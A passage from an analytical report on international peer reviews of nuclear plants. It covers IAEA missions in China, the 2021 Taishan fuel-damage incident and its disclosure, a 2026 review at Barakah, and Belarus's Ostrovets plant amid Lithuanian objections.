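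Hong Kong officials were interested in what they could learn from a review. In January 1987 a British diplomat in Vienna sent them a set of IAEA documents with a covering letter, *IAEA: OSARTs* (Ogden, 1987). As far as the diplomat knew, the only OSART report that had become public was the one on a Swedish plant. If China kept its first reports private, so did almost every other host.

In September 1987 builders at Daya Bay discovered that a contractor had misread a drawing and left out 316 of the 576 steel bars in the first layer of a reactor's foundation. Work stopped until November, when it resumed with a repair that the French design team had recommended and the Chinese regulator had approved. *A nuclear industry wake-up call* (Clifford, 2011) credits the Hong Kong partner, CLP, with insisting that the problem become public. This account differs from government records of the time on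 when the fault was found, so it is not fully reliable. Still, it suggests that Daya Bay had an advantage over Qinshan, because a part-owner with worried customers was present throughout construction. An IAEA team came for two or three weeks and did not inspect foundations.

China was less forthcoming with Hong Kong about accidents. Talks on coordinating emergency plans began in June 1992. In March 1993, Britain's DTI complained in a note, *Daya Bay Nuclear Power Station*, that progress was slow and that the Chinese negotiators had authority to discuss only emergencies beyond the plant's boundary. After the first reactor started, Hong Kong officials refused to give legislators details of the talks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legco in dark over Daya Bay*. The plan was still unfinished on the day Premier Li Peng opened the plant, the newspaper reported in *Daya Bay safety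 plan incomplete*.

In 1993 China was preparing to let 15 foreign specialists review the plant while limiting what it would discuss with the government of Hong Kong, which was responsible for millions of people nearby. The specialists could help the plant and had no political standing to make demands of it, whereas Hong Kong's officials could have used the same information to press for changes.

The two sides set up an official notification channel in the mid-1990s. The Legislative Council's *Daya Bay Contingency Plan*, a 2021 brief for a mock debate, says Hong Kong also has 12 radiation monitoring stations of its own, so it does not depend entirely on being notified. The IAEA's 1996 team listed several failures to comply with the plant's own rules, but the brief says the agency's reviews ensured "strict compliance with international safety standards". That wording shows how useful the visits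 became as reassurance.

### Learning, lenders and exports

The desire to learn is the motive that fits the dates best. China first invited reviewers to the plant its own engineers had designed, where the operator had no foreign supplier to advise it. China had been studying IAEA codes since 1982 to write its own rules, and it sent an expert abroad with an IAEA team before it hosted one. The 1996 team described managers as eager for criticism, which also supports this motive, although a host has good reason to appear eager.

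Foreign suppliers and lenders may have wanted an IAEA review of Daya Bay, but there is little sign that they required one. The companies signed their contracts and the related loan agreements in September 1986, and a year later China still had not invited the IAEA to review the plant. Lenders who had required a review would probably have wanted a firmer commitment than an assurance to visiting legislators. Pressure from suppliers and lenders also doesn't explain the invitation to review Qinshan, which was a domestic project, though it used some imported equipment.

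Exports are an even weaker explanation for the early missions. The Chinese government's 1998 nuclear policy statement includes attracting foreign capital and technology, keeping control of design and making more equipment at home, but it does not mention selling reactors abroad. China was already building a reactor in Pakistan by then, and a Pakistani observer joined the 1996 team at Daya Bay, so officials may have seen some commercial benefit. But an OSART team does not assess a reactor's design, which is what a foreign buyer would most want checked.

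### From three reactors to 57

By the end of 1997 the IAEA had reviewed both of China's plants, which had three reactors in total. China has since built reactors much faster than it has invited review teams. In June 2025 it had 57 reactors in operation and 29 under construction, according to the IAEA (2025).

The IAEA's table lists seven more missions from 2001 to 2019. If each covered two reactors that no earlier team had reviewed, OSART teams would have reviewed 17 of China's 57 reactors, or 30%. The true share is probably lower if any of the seven returned to a plant already reviewed, and higher if a team covered a larger site. Either way, most Chinese reactors have probably never had an OSART mission.

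Later hosts included Ling Ao, next to Daya Bay, according to FactWire's *IAEA to review controversial Taishan plant safety before launch*. A team spent 26 January to 12 February 2004 at Tianwan, where Russian-designed reactors were about to start up. This time the scope included chemistry and emergency planning, according to the IAEA's public summary. Taishan followed in 2017, and Fangjiashan, beside Qinshan, was evidently the host in 2019. The IAEA reported that its experts there watched work in progress and found the staff "very open", though a polite remark like this is weak evidence by itself.

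About half of China's known missions went to plants that had not yet started up. As at Gorky, the reviewers there could not watch a shift crew run the reactor. When a country mostly offers new plants for review, outsiders also learn little about its older ones.

China opened its oldest reactor, Qinshan 1, to a different kind of review in June 2017. A 12-member IAEA team examined how the plant was managing ageing equipment, because the operator wanted to run the reactor beyond its 30-year design life. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the experts came from nine countries, including France and the United States. The IAEA sent a smaller team back in May 2019, after the operator had asked the Chinese regulator to let the reactor run for another 20 years (IAEA, 2019).

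The IAEA published the grades from that return visit. Of 15 issues, the plant had resolved five, made satisfactory progress on nine and made insufficient progress on one. This is better evidence on the fifth test, whether hosts act on unwelcome findings, than anything published about the Daya Bay follow-up. The operator had a practical reason to do the work because it needed a new licence, but it also let the IAEA publish the insufficient grade while the application was pending.

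Reviews of the regulator can affect safety at plants that no foreign team has visited, because the regulator inspects all of them. An IAEA team reviewed China's regulator in July 2010, and its full report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), is public. A later team wanted the regulator to document how it plans inspections, set up a programme to oversee safety culture and clarify how it would protect people in a nuclear emergency, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. These gaps are significant because the regulator supervises 57 reactors.

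WANO's regular peer reviews cover many more Chinese reactors than the IAEA's missions do. WANO's Shanghai office puts some of its staff close to the world's fastest-growing group of plants. The office could also reduce foreign involvement in reviews if Chinese operators came to rely mainly on one another, but in July 2022 those operators were still spread across all four of WANO's regional centres.

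### Scrutiny of a learner and of a rival

China hosted reviewers even during political disputes with Western governments. Those governments imposed sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and China received missions in each of the next two years. An American expert was on the team that returned to Qinshan in May 2019, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses long term operation of China's Qinshan 1*. China and the United States were in a trade war at the time.

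But China risked little by hosting reviewers in the early years. Its operators had no long record of failures to defend. At Daya Bay the procedures under criticism were French, and at Qinshan the Chinese design was outside the teams' remit. China also had much to learn from the reviewers' industries and few commercial secrets to protect from them. The early missions are therefore weak evidence of how a country behaves once it competes with its reviewers.

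The June 2025 mission to San'ao is more informative on that point. The plant's owner, China General Nuclear Power Group, was building two HPR1000 reactors there, using a Chinese design that China also exports. The IAEA's 15-member team spent 17 days at the plant and identified several practices for other operators to copy, including an AI-supported system for starting up the plant. Chinese engineers now also review plants abroad, as they did at Novovoronezh and Shin Kori.

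The San'ao team recommended better training in preventing errors and stricter compliance with the rules for working near live electrical equipment. The plant also had to finish its guidelines for severe accidents, along with the training and mobile equipment arrangements needed to use them. This was a substantial criticism of a plant expected to begin commercial operation in 2026, and the IAEA announced it within days of the visit. China already knew how to run reactors, yet it had asked for the review and accepted public criticism of a design it was trying to sell. It had also chosen a plant with no operating record for what appears to have been its first OSART mission in about six years.

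## Evidence from an incident: damaged fuel at Taishan in 2021

IAEA teams visit Chinese plants by appointment, but in 2021 the Taishan plant, 140 km west of Hong Kong, had unexpected leaks from the fuel in one of its reactors. The plant's managers, owners and regulator had to decide whom to tell.

### The reactor and its fuel

Taishan has two EPRs, large pressurised-water reactors from the French company Framatome. They were the first EPRs to enter commercial operation, in December 2018 and September 2019. China General Nuclear (CGN) owns 51% of the joint venture that runs them, Électricité de France (EDF) owns 30%, and a provincial utility owns the rest. EDF is also Framatome's main owner, and in 2021 it was building another EPR at Flamanville in France.

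The fuel is a ceramic form of uranium, made into pellets and stacked inside thin metal tubes called cladding. A filled tube is a fuel rod. According to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*, the core of Taishan 1 contains 241 bundles, called assemblies, of 265 rods each, or 63,865 rods in total.

When uranium atoms split, they produce radioactive gases such as krypton and xenon, which the cladding normally traps. If the cladding cracks or wears through, the gases escape into the cooling water and build up there, because the water circulates in a closed loop called the primary circuit. Operators monitor the water continuously to estimate how many rods are leaking, but they cannot count them until they shut down the reactor and unload the fuel.

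If a fuel rod leaks, the pipes of the primary circuit and the containment building still separate it from the public. In 2006 the world average was about 14 leaks per million rods, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. At that rate, a core the size of Taishan's would have about one leak.

### From the first signs to the restart

Taishan 1 started its second fuel cycle in September 2020. CRIIRAD, a French association that monitors radioactivity, wrote to the French regulator that the first signs of failing cladding appeared that October (*Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident*, 2021). EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* gives no starting date and says only that the readings became abnormal "gradually".

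In late May 2021 Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a possible problem at Taishan. It wanted to use American technical help there, which required a US government waiver. It formally requested the waiver on 3 June, then asked for a faster decision on 8 June, describing "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public", according to CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021). The phrase is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because an "imminent radiological threat" was one of only two grounds for granting the waiver. American officials thought the leak was not at "crisis level".

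CNN asked Framatome for comment on 11 June. Hours later, the company publicly acknowledged a "performance issue" and said the plant was operating within its safety parameters. On 13 June the plant announced that both reactors met all requirements and that radiation readings nearby were normal.

CNN published its story on 14 June. The same day, EDF disclosed that gas had built up in the primary circuit and asked for an extraordinary board meeting at which the managers would "present all the data", according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR experiences 'performance issue'*. On 15 June China's foreign ministry still said only that radiation levels around the plant were normal, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021).

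S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reports that the Chinese regulator gave the first official explanation on 16 June. The regulator estimated that about five rods had damaged cladding. It attributed such damage to "uncontrollable factors" in making, transporting and loading fuel, and called it common.

The joint venture's board met on 22 July. Afterwards EDF (2021) announced that the situation was "evolving" and that, under its own procedures, it would have shut down the reactor if it were in France, to assess the damage and stop it from getting worse. It added that the decision at Taishan belonged to the joint venture. On 30 July, CGN announced a shutdown. Staff finished unloading the fuel on 22 August, with Framatome's experts taking part.

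The Chinese regulator inspected the reactor from 26 to 29 July 2022 and approved its restart. CGN reconnected it to the grid on 15 August, more than a year after the shutdown, without disclosing the cause or extent of the damage, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* (2022).

### Who knew, and when

| Party | Earliest sign that it knew | First public statement on the plant's condition | Content |
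|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture, with CGN as majority owner | October 2020, according to CRIIRAD | 13 June 2021 | Operation and radiation readings normal |
| Framatome | Late May 2021 | 11 June | "Performance issue" |
| Chinese regulator | By 8 June, according to Framatome's memo | 16 June | About five damaged rods |
| French regulator | 12 June | 17 June | Talks with the Chinese regulator |
| EDF | 14 June at the latest | 14 June | Gas in the primary circuit |
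| Hong Kong government | No notice about the gas | 15 June | Radiation in Hong Kong normal |

EDF probably knew earlier than the table suggests, since it controlled Framatome and helped run the plant. But its request for a board meeting implies that even a 30% owner did not have all the data. Bloomberg's *China Nuclear Plant Issue Prompts Call for Meeting From EDF* reported that EDF was seeking more information while CGN insisted the plant was safe.

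The French regulator, ASN, proposed technical talks to its Chinese counterpart on 12 June, before CNN's story appeared. The Chinese regulator agreed and on 16 June briefed a group of regulators from countries with EPRs, according to ASN's *Taishan EPR* (2021). The public heard its account the same day. However, on 15 December, nearly four months after staff had unloaded the fuel, ASN told CRIIRAD that it had no precise information about the damage. ASN also said it would not let Flamanville start up until EDF had submitted a file on the lessons from Taishan, CRIIRAD reported.

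Hong Kong received less information. Guangdong province had agreed to notify the city of events at the province's nuclear plants, including those at Level 0, the bottom of the international scale. Guangdong had sent two Level 0 notices about Taishan in 2021, for events on 21 February and 5 April, but none about the gas, according to the Hong Kong government's *Situation at Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021). A reporter asked the security secretary, John Lee, whether he would release the plant's figures to reassure the public. He replied that the release of information followed international standards.

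Nuclear Engineering International reported that, on another occasion, Guangdong notified Hong Kong of a small seepage of water beside a door at Taishan 2. A notification scheme that covers minor water seepage but not a growing fuel leak gives neighbours a poor idea of a reactor's condition, even if everyone follows it.

### The dispute over operating limits

Framatome made the most serious allegation against the Chinese regulator in its memo of 8 June. The joint venture had to shut the reactor down if the gas exceeded a certain limit. According to the memo, this limit originally matched the French one, but the regulator more than doubled it as more rods failed. By 30 May the gas had reached 90% of the new limit, which, if those figures are right, was more than 1.8 times the original limit.

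The regulator denied raising the acceptable level of radiation outside the plant. It said the limit it had approved was for gas in the cooling water and had "nothing to do with" radiation detection outside. This is a better answer to CNN's summary of the memo than to the memo itself. Framatome had described a shutdown limit meant to keep doses outside the plant acceptable, and such a limit could well apply to the cooling water. In its reply, as World Nuclear News reported it, the regulator did not say whether it had raised the limit for the water.

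CNN's story also has errors that make it less reliable on this point. It describes the Chinese regulator as a military agency, apparently confusing it with an American body that has the same initials. But CNN quoted the memo directly, and Framatome did not disown the memo.

EDF's July statement partly supports the Chinese side, confirming that the readings were below Taishan's limits and that those limits were consistent with international practice. An operator can set itself a stricter rule than the regulator's, so EDF could accept the limits and still say it would have shut the reactor down. Neither the regulator nor Framatome published the old and new limits, so outsiders cannot determine whether the regulator relaxed a safety rule to keep the reactor running.

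### What had gone wrong

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from France. *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022), by IRSN, the institute that advised the French regulator, found that "numerous" rods had leaked, all in assemblies that had spent the first fuel cycle at the edge of the core. A whistleblower had told CRIIRAD that about 70 rods in about 30 assemblies had leaked. The Chinese regulator's estimate of five may have been reasonable in June, because it relied on the cooling water and the damage was still spreading, but the final total was far higher.

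Small springs hold each rod in place. At the bottom of the edge assemblies, many springs had corroded and broken under stresses left over from manufacturing. The loose rods then vibrated against the broken springs until the cladding wore through. Neutrons normally relax the stress in new springs, but few reach that part of an EPR's core. The slow increase in power when Taishan 1 first started up made the problem worse.

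Some of EDF's reactors in France had suffered the same failure in the early 2010s. In 2019 the manufacturer began heat-treating the spring alloy to prevent it, but it had already made the first fuel for both Taishan 1 and Flamanville, according to ASN's *Réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2023). The leaks were therefore at least as embarrassing for the French suppliers as for the Chinese operator, and Framatome and EDF had commercial reasons of their own to call the problem a "performance issue".

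Inspectors also found a fault in the reactor's design. Water entered the core unevenly from the bottom of the vessel and made the fuel assemblies sway. The grids that hold the fuel rods wore down where they touched the surrounding steel, and the power in each quarter of the core fluctuated about once a second. Framatome had not predicted this from its tests on a one-fifth-scale model. In older French reactors, instruments enter through the bottom of the vessel, and the structures that support them also steady the flow. IRSN's *Que s'est-il passé à Flamanville et quels enseignements en a-t-on tirés ?* (2022) explains that the EPR's designers had removed the openings for these instruments to make the vessel safer.

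The whistleblower had blamed this flow for most of the damage. According to the French findings, the vessel did have a design fault, but the springs were the main cause of the leaks.

### What France changed

EDF replaced the 64 assemblies intended for the edge of Flamanville's first core with ones that had heat-treated springs and a stiffer structure. It also adjusted the settings that trigger automatic reactor shutdown and planned to alter the flow at the bottom of the vessel after the first few fuel cycles.

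Taishan's fuel had a third problem, cladding that corroded faster than expected. The same corrosion had already appeared in some French reactors, mainly in low-iron cladding. EDF rearranged Flamanville's first core to keep out the most sensitive rods as far as possible. IRSN (2023) approved the change but warned that nobody yet fully understood the corrosion. In 2025 EDF announced that it would rebuild the whole core with reinforced fuel during the reactor's first long shutdown, expected in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EDF to restructure Flamanville 3 EPR core*. Flamanville had no leaking rods when EDF made the announcement.

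These changes are good evidence that the Chinese operator eventually shared detailed results with its French partners, because EDF could not have redesigned its fuel on the basis of CGN's public statements.

### The reply that the damage was within limits

CGN maintained that the damage was "still within the allowable range" and that the reactor could have kept running. The available figures support this. The Chinese regulator said the design allowed for damage to 0.25% of the rods, or about 160. Five rods are less than 0.01% of the total, and the whistleblower's figure of 70 is 0.11%. Hong Kong's monitoring stations detected nothing unusual. Plants elsewhere also run with a few leaking rods, and announcing each one might frighten people for no benefit. The silence before June 2021 is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up.

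However, staying within limits does not explain why CGN withheld the final count of damaged rods. Staff could examine the rods directly from late August 2021, and the results mattered to people in Finland, France and Britain who lived near EPRs or soon would. Taishan did badly on the fourth of the five tests, which is whether the host publishes the result.

It did better on the fifth, whether the host acts on unwelcome findings. The joint venture shut down a 1,750-megawatt reactor about six months early, eight days after its minority owner said publicly that it would shut the reactor down if it were in France. The publicity and the spreading damage may have influenced the decision, but it was costly and no rule seems to have required it.

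### Outside reviews at Taishan

A Pre-OSART team visited the plant from 9 to 26 January 2017, before either reactor started up. It made 13 recommendations and 10 suggestions, according to the public summary in the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan* (2017). The team wanted the plant to control fire hazards better while builders and operators shared the site, to complete and test its emergency plan before loading fuel, and to take stricter measures to keep stray objects out of equipment. Such debris can damage cladding, but it did not cause the 2021 leaks, and the design of springs and reactor vessels was outside the scope of the review.

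Taishan's managers invited the team to return in about 18 months, but the IAEA has not published any results from a follow-up visit. There is no public sign that the agency sent a mission after the fuel damage. In June 2021 it passed on China's account of a "minor" cladding failure and did not report any check of its own (IAEA, 2021). According to Sortir du nucléaire (2023), a French anti-nuclear group, a delegation from the French regulator visited Taishan in 2023 and discussed operating experience. This was an exchange between regulators rather than a review. WANO may have examined the plant, but its findings would be confidential.

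### The Barakah mission of 2026

The United Arab Emirates invited the IAEA in after an emergency at its Barakah plant. On 17 May 2026 a drone strike started a fire in a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. Unit 3 lost outside power and relied on diesel generators for about 24 hours. It was the first known case of a military attack cutting off outside power to an operating commercial reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026).

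Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had visited the site by 2 June. That autumn, at the government's request, six experts spent eight days examining how the plant and the national authorities had responded, and visited the affected areas and the emergency facilities. The team praised the quick return of outside power but recommended stronger emergency arrangements, more resilient infrastructure and better coordination between safety and security staff, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

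Barakah shows that the IAEA can review a plant's response to an event if a government asks, so China could have requested a similar review. But the decision was easier for the Emirates because they were the victims of an attack, their staff had handled it well, and a mission was likely to bring sympathy as well as advice. At Taishan, reviewers would have been examining a fault in the plant's own fuel and the regulator's decision to let the reactor keep running. The Emirates might also have been less willing to invite a review if Barakah's fuel had failed.

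### What one incident can show

The incident shows that hosting an IAEA team in 2017 did not commit Taishan's operator to openness four years later, and that the operator would share technical details with foreign partners while withholding them from the public. A single incident cannot establish how often Chinese operators keep quiet about faults.

Framatome needed American permission, so it wrote to the US government, and the leak became known when CNN obtained the memo. Most of China's newer reactors have no foreign part-owner or designer with a reason to write such a letter. A similar fault at one of them might never become public, so the lack of similar reports from those plants is poor evidence that their fuel is sound.

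## Evidence from a contested plant: Belarus, Lithuania and Ostrovets

Lithuania had no stake in the Ostrovets plant, unlike the minority owner at Taishan, which could ask the managers for data and disagree with them in public. Ostrovets (or Astravets) is in north-western Belarus, about 50 km from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Rosatom built the plant, largely with a Russian state loan. The plant has two VVER-1200s, modern pressurised-water reactors of 1,194 megawatts each. Construction began in November 2013, and the first unit started producing electricity in November 2020.

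Lithuania, which had shut its last reactor in 2009 to keep its promise to the EU, opposed Ostrovets throughout. It would share the consequences of a serious accident but had no say in how Belarus ran the plant.

### What the reviewers examined

Belarus often invited outside experts. The IAEA sent two missions in 2008 to study ground conditions at three possible sites. In 2012 another mission examined the country's nuclear infrastructure, meaning the laws, institutions and trained staff it would need, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes SEED mission to Belarus*. The main reviews since then appear below. ENSREG, the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group, brings together the national regulators of EU countries.

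| Date | Reviewer | Subject | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016, December 2021 | IAEA | The Belarusian regulator | Full report on the 2021 visit |
| January 2017 | IAEA | Hazards at the site | Full report |
| March 2018 | ENSREG | "Stress test" of the plant's resistance to extreme events | Full report, Belarus's own study and its answers to questions |
| August 2019 | IAEA | Readiness to operate (Pre-OSART) | Summary |
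| August and October 2020 | WANO | Readiness of Unit 1 | Announcements |
| February and August–September 2021 | ENSREG | Progress since the stress test | Two reports |
| October 2021 | IAEA | Progress since the Pre-OSART | Announcement |
| November–December 2021 | WANO | Readiness of Unit 2 | Announcement |
| March 2025 | WANO | The operating plant | Announcement |

The IAEA also reviewed emergency preparedness in October 2018 and security in 2021. NucNet (2021) reported that the security review was the third in Belarus, after visits in 2000 and 2009. Altogether, the agency sent at least 11 missions between 2008 and 2021.

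The 2019 Pre-OSART mission looked most closely at how staff would run the plant. Its 15 members spent 18 days there, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews pre-operational safety at Belarusian plant*. They covered 11 areas, including emergency preparedness, which the missions to Russia's Balakovo and Leningrad plants had left out. The experts came from eight countries, including the United States, France and Russia. Russia built the plant, but the ban on reviewers from the host country does not apply to the country that built it.

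According to the IAEA, the team made 11 recommendations and eight suggestions, about as many as at Taishan before its start-up. Managers needed to supervise commissioning (testing a new plant's equipment) more closely, keep stray objects out of safety systems, and set up a programme for learning from events at Ostrovets and elsewhere. The agency published its report in May 2020, nine months after the visit but before the plant started up, according to BelTA's *IAEA issues report following PreOSART mission to Belarus* (2020).

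Six reviewers returned in October 2021, when Unit 1 had been running for a year. The plant had resolved several findings, including those on its accident management programme, according to World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets*. It still had work to do on its management system, fire protection and chemical storage. The IAEA calendar has no file with the grades from this or other follow-up visits. That December, the IAEA found that the regulator still needed to adapt its inspections and its inspectors' training to an operating plant.

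The plant has belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre since 2015 but has not yet reported a full OSART mission. BelTA's *Belarus to host IAEA's OSART mission in 2025* (2023) reported that the energy minister planned one for 2025. The date later moved to 2026, and Russian specialists rehearsed the mission with Unit 2 staff, according to Belarus.by, the government's website. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the team had come. IAEA inspectors visited in June, but for safeguards, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspects Belarusian NPP, nuclear research institute* (2026).

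### The choice of site

Lithuania's most basic objection was to the plant's location, which it challenged under the Espoo Convention. This 1991 treaty requires a government to consult its neighbours and describe the alternatives when it plans a project that could cause serious environmental harm across a border.

In June 2014 the parties to the Espoo Convention decided that Belarus was not complying with it when construction began. They asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and to approach the IAEA for an independent assessment (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). According to a Lithuanian paper for the Council of the EU, the parties were due to return to the case at their 2017 meeting, which Belarus hosted in Minsk, but postponed doing so.

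The parties to the Espoo Convention finally ruled on the plant in Geneva in February 2019. Its environmental assessment mentioned alternative locations, but the parties thought Belarus had given too little information about its choice of site for them to find it in compliance. *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019), an article by the Belarusian opposition outlet Charter 97, describes the decision.

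Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention does not define "sufficient" information and that the committee handling the case had not explained what was missing. It also complained that Belarus had no chance to comment officially on the claims. The environment ministry blamed Lithuania's "politicized position", according to BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019). If the committee did not identify the gaps, Belarus had a fair complaint, because it could not easily have known what information to supply.

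Belarus could also point to a long search for a site. Officials had started with 74 locations in the early 1980s and narrowed them to three on grounds of safety and cost. But this history does not show how much weight they gave to the people across the border in Vilnius.

Lithuania's foreign minister, Linas Linkevičius, said that the choice of site was "without justification" and that the international community had reaffirmed this, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This went further than the decision, in which the parties found the explanation for the choice inadequate but did not find the site unsafe.

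The parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed Belarus's violation in December 2020, a month after the plant started up. They did so again in December 2023, unanimously, and noted insufficient progress, according to *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (Lithuania's Ministry of the Environment, 2023). By then the convention's Implementation Committee was receiving annual reports from both governments, and each government's comments on the other's report. Belarus had neither moved the plant nor stopped it, despite nearly a decade of decisions in Lithuania's favour.

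### The scope of the 2017 site review

Belarus asked the IAEA for a site review in September 2014, three months after the Espoo parties had proposed an independent assessment. The agency conducts such reviews through its Site and External Events Design (SEED) service, which lets a government choose among modules covering its regulations, its selection of a site, the site's surroundings and the design's protection against outside hazards. Belarus and the IAEA agreed on the scope in July 2016, and the review took place in January 2017, more than three years after construction had started.

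The IAEA's *Safety of the Belarusian NPP against Site Specific External Hazards* (2017) describes five days of meetings at the energy ministry in Minsk. The programme included no visit to Ostrovets. The team consisted of four IAEA staff, including a press officer, and two outside experts, from France and Hungary. They reviewed two chapters of the plant's preliminary safety report, checking which hazards the designers had considered, how severe each could be at Ostrovets, and whether the plant was designed to withstand more than that.

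The strongest earthquake shaking expected at the site once in 10,000 years was 0.10 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. The designers had allowed for 0.12 g, a margin of 20%. The site stood 51.5 metres above the highest estimated flood. The team concluded that Belarus had taken appropriate steps on all the relevant hazards, but suggested better documentation of lightning, electromagnetic interference and how local soil affects shaking.

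The assessment of aircraft crashes was more open to dispute. The design could withstand a 5.7-tonne light aircraft flying at 100 metres per second. For larger aircraft, Belarus relied on a no-fly zone and on diverting air routes. The reviewers recorded "no safety issues", but a no-fly zone does not stop a deliberate crash, though it makes an accidental one less likely. Belarus assessed the risk from Lithuanian military aircraft using data that Lithuania had supplied, so the two governments cooperated on some details.

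Lithuania objected that Belarus had requested only part of the service. Belarusian NPP, the plant's operator, reported that Belarus's energy ministry had responded to similar criticism in the media that the review "was not comprehensive". The ministry said Belarus had requested the mission in line with the Espoo recommendations, to improve confidence between the countries. A deputy energy minister said those recommendations had also determined the scope, according to BelTA's *Belarus expects to get IAEA SEED mission's report soon* (2017). The IAEA held that states choose modules according to their needs, and that its findings do not replace the comprehensive safety assessment required for a licence.

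Belarus followed the IAEA's rules and let the agency publish the whole report, including the tables for individual hazards. But the central dispute was over why Belarus had chosen Ostrovets, and the review's agreed scope did not include comparing the site with the rejected ones. A foreign ministry spokesman had also said beforehand, according to BelTA, that the experts would assess the plant against "external and internal risks", but they looked only at external hazards.

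### The reactor vessel

In July 2016 workers at Ostrovets mishandled the Unit 1 reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the reactor's fuel, while lifting it. Belarusian officials confirmed the incident only after reports of it became public. Rosatom maintained that the vessel was undamaged but agreed to replace it.

Replacing the vessel removed the immediate concern about it, but not Lithuania's wider worry that builders who had not promptly disclosed a mistake with the largest piece of equipment might keep quiet about smaller ones. Ostrovets had no Lithuanian part-owner that could insist on disclosure, as the Hong Kong partner reportedly did at Daya Bay.

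The IAEA reviewed site hazards six months after the incident, but investigating a damaged component was outside that review's scope. The Pre-OSART team, which arrived in 2019, did not review design or manufacture either. Its advice to supervise commissioning more closely and keep stray objects out of equipment suggests that managers did not yet have full control of work at the site, but it is not evidence that anything installed there was defective.

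### Starting up before the EU recommendations were complete

After the Fukushima accident, the EU had its plants tested on paper against extreme earthquakes and floods, a long loss of power or cooling, and a severe accident. In June 2011 Belarus agreed to carry out the same stress test voluntarily, although it had not yet started building the Ostrovets plant.

Belarus sent its study to the EU in October 2017. ENSREG published it and took questions from the public for two months. A team of 17 experts then visited Belarus in March 2018, accompanied by observers from the IAEA, Russia and Iran. According to Belarus.by, regulators from 14 countries, including Lithuania, studied the report. Belarus thus let Lithuania's nuclear regulator take part in the review, even though it accused Lithuania of politicising the plant.

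In 2019 Belarus submitted a plan for carrying out the recommendations, which it updated in January 2020. In July 2020 the reviewers sent 93 questions about the plan, and Belarus replied in October and November. A Lithuanian paper for the Council of the EU (2020) gave 7 November as the start date for power generation. ENSREG had planned its inspection for December but postponed it because of the pandemic. Unit 1 therefore started producing electricity before the EU's experts had checked the improvements on site.

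In February 2021 the European Parliament urged the Commission to consider demanding that Belarus suspend the plant until it had met all the recommendations. PrimePress' *ENSREG experts admit progress in implementing safety recommendations* reports that the parliament also called the plant a geopolitical project of Belarus and Russia.

ENSREG's experts visited the site on 9 and 10 February and focused on seven priority issues. They found progress on all the related recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *Ensreg approves Ostrovets peer review report*, though the work was not necessarily finished. A longer visit in August and September covered every recommendation.

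Nuclear Engineering International reported that Belarus had implemented 17 of the 22 recommendations (77%) by November 2021, which is still the latest published figure. It is not comparable with the IAEA's 97% for OSART findings, because the IAEA's figure includes unfinished work. The European Commission promised to follow up the remaining recommendations, according to its *The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group peer review* (2021).

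The stress test was voluntary and gave ENSREG no power to delay a start-up, so Belarus broke no rule by starting the plant. EU operators had also kept their reactors running while making the improvements that their own stress tests called for. However, closing those reactors would have cut the electricity supply, whereas Ostrovets had not yet supplied any. Waiting would have cost Belarus money, but engineers can modify equipment far more easily before it becomes radioactive. Lithuania therefore had a good argument for delay, even though the missing improvements did not prove that the plant was dangerous.

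### How reviews became endorsements

Belarus and Rosatom often presented narrow reviews as approval of the whole plant. A month after the site review, Rosatom Newsletter's *Belarus NPP* (2017) said in its headline that the plant had addressed "all safety threats". It credited Belarus with the idea of inviting the mission and did not mention in its opening account that the Espoo parties had asked for an independent assessment. In October 2020 the energy ministry announced that WANO had found no shortcomings at Unit 1, according to PrimePress' *WANO experts find no shortcomings during prelaunch inspection of 1st power unit* (2020). WANO's report was confidential, so nobody outside the industry could check the ministry's claim against it.

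The head of Rosatom's office in Belarus later told a television channel that the plant's technologies had "successfully passed all IAEA inspections" in Russia, according to The Minsk Times' *Expert on BelNPP potential*. A reactor design cannot pass an OSART mission, because these missions do not review designs.

A host can create this impression without lying by inviting one team to study earthquakes, another to study training and a third to study the regulator, then listing all the visits together. Each team may do honest work within its scope. Readers see a dozen missions and assume that somebody examined whatever worries them, but at Ostrovets no published scope included the vessel incident or a full comparison of sites.

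The IAEA made the site review easier to use in this way by bringing a press officer to Minsk and holding a media event on the final day, three months before the date on its report. BelTA reported that Greg Rzentkowski, the IAEA's director of nuclear installation safety, told reporters at the event that Belarus had taken "due account" of all external hazards in the design. His statement was accurate, but few television viewers would read the warning on the report's title page that the review did not replace a comprehensive assessment.

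Not all of the publicity was misleading. Ten days after the review, the operator's website listed the team's suggestions about lightning, electromagnetic effects and ground motion (Belarusian NPP (2017)). Belarus also allowed enough information to be published for others to challenge its claims.

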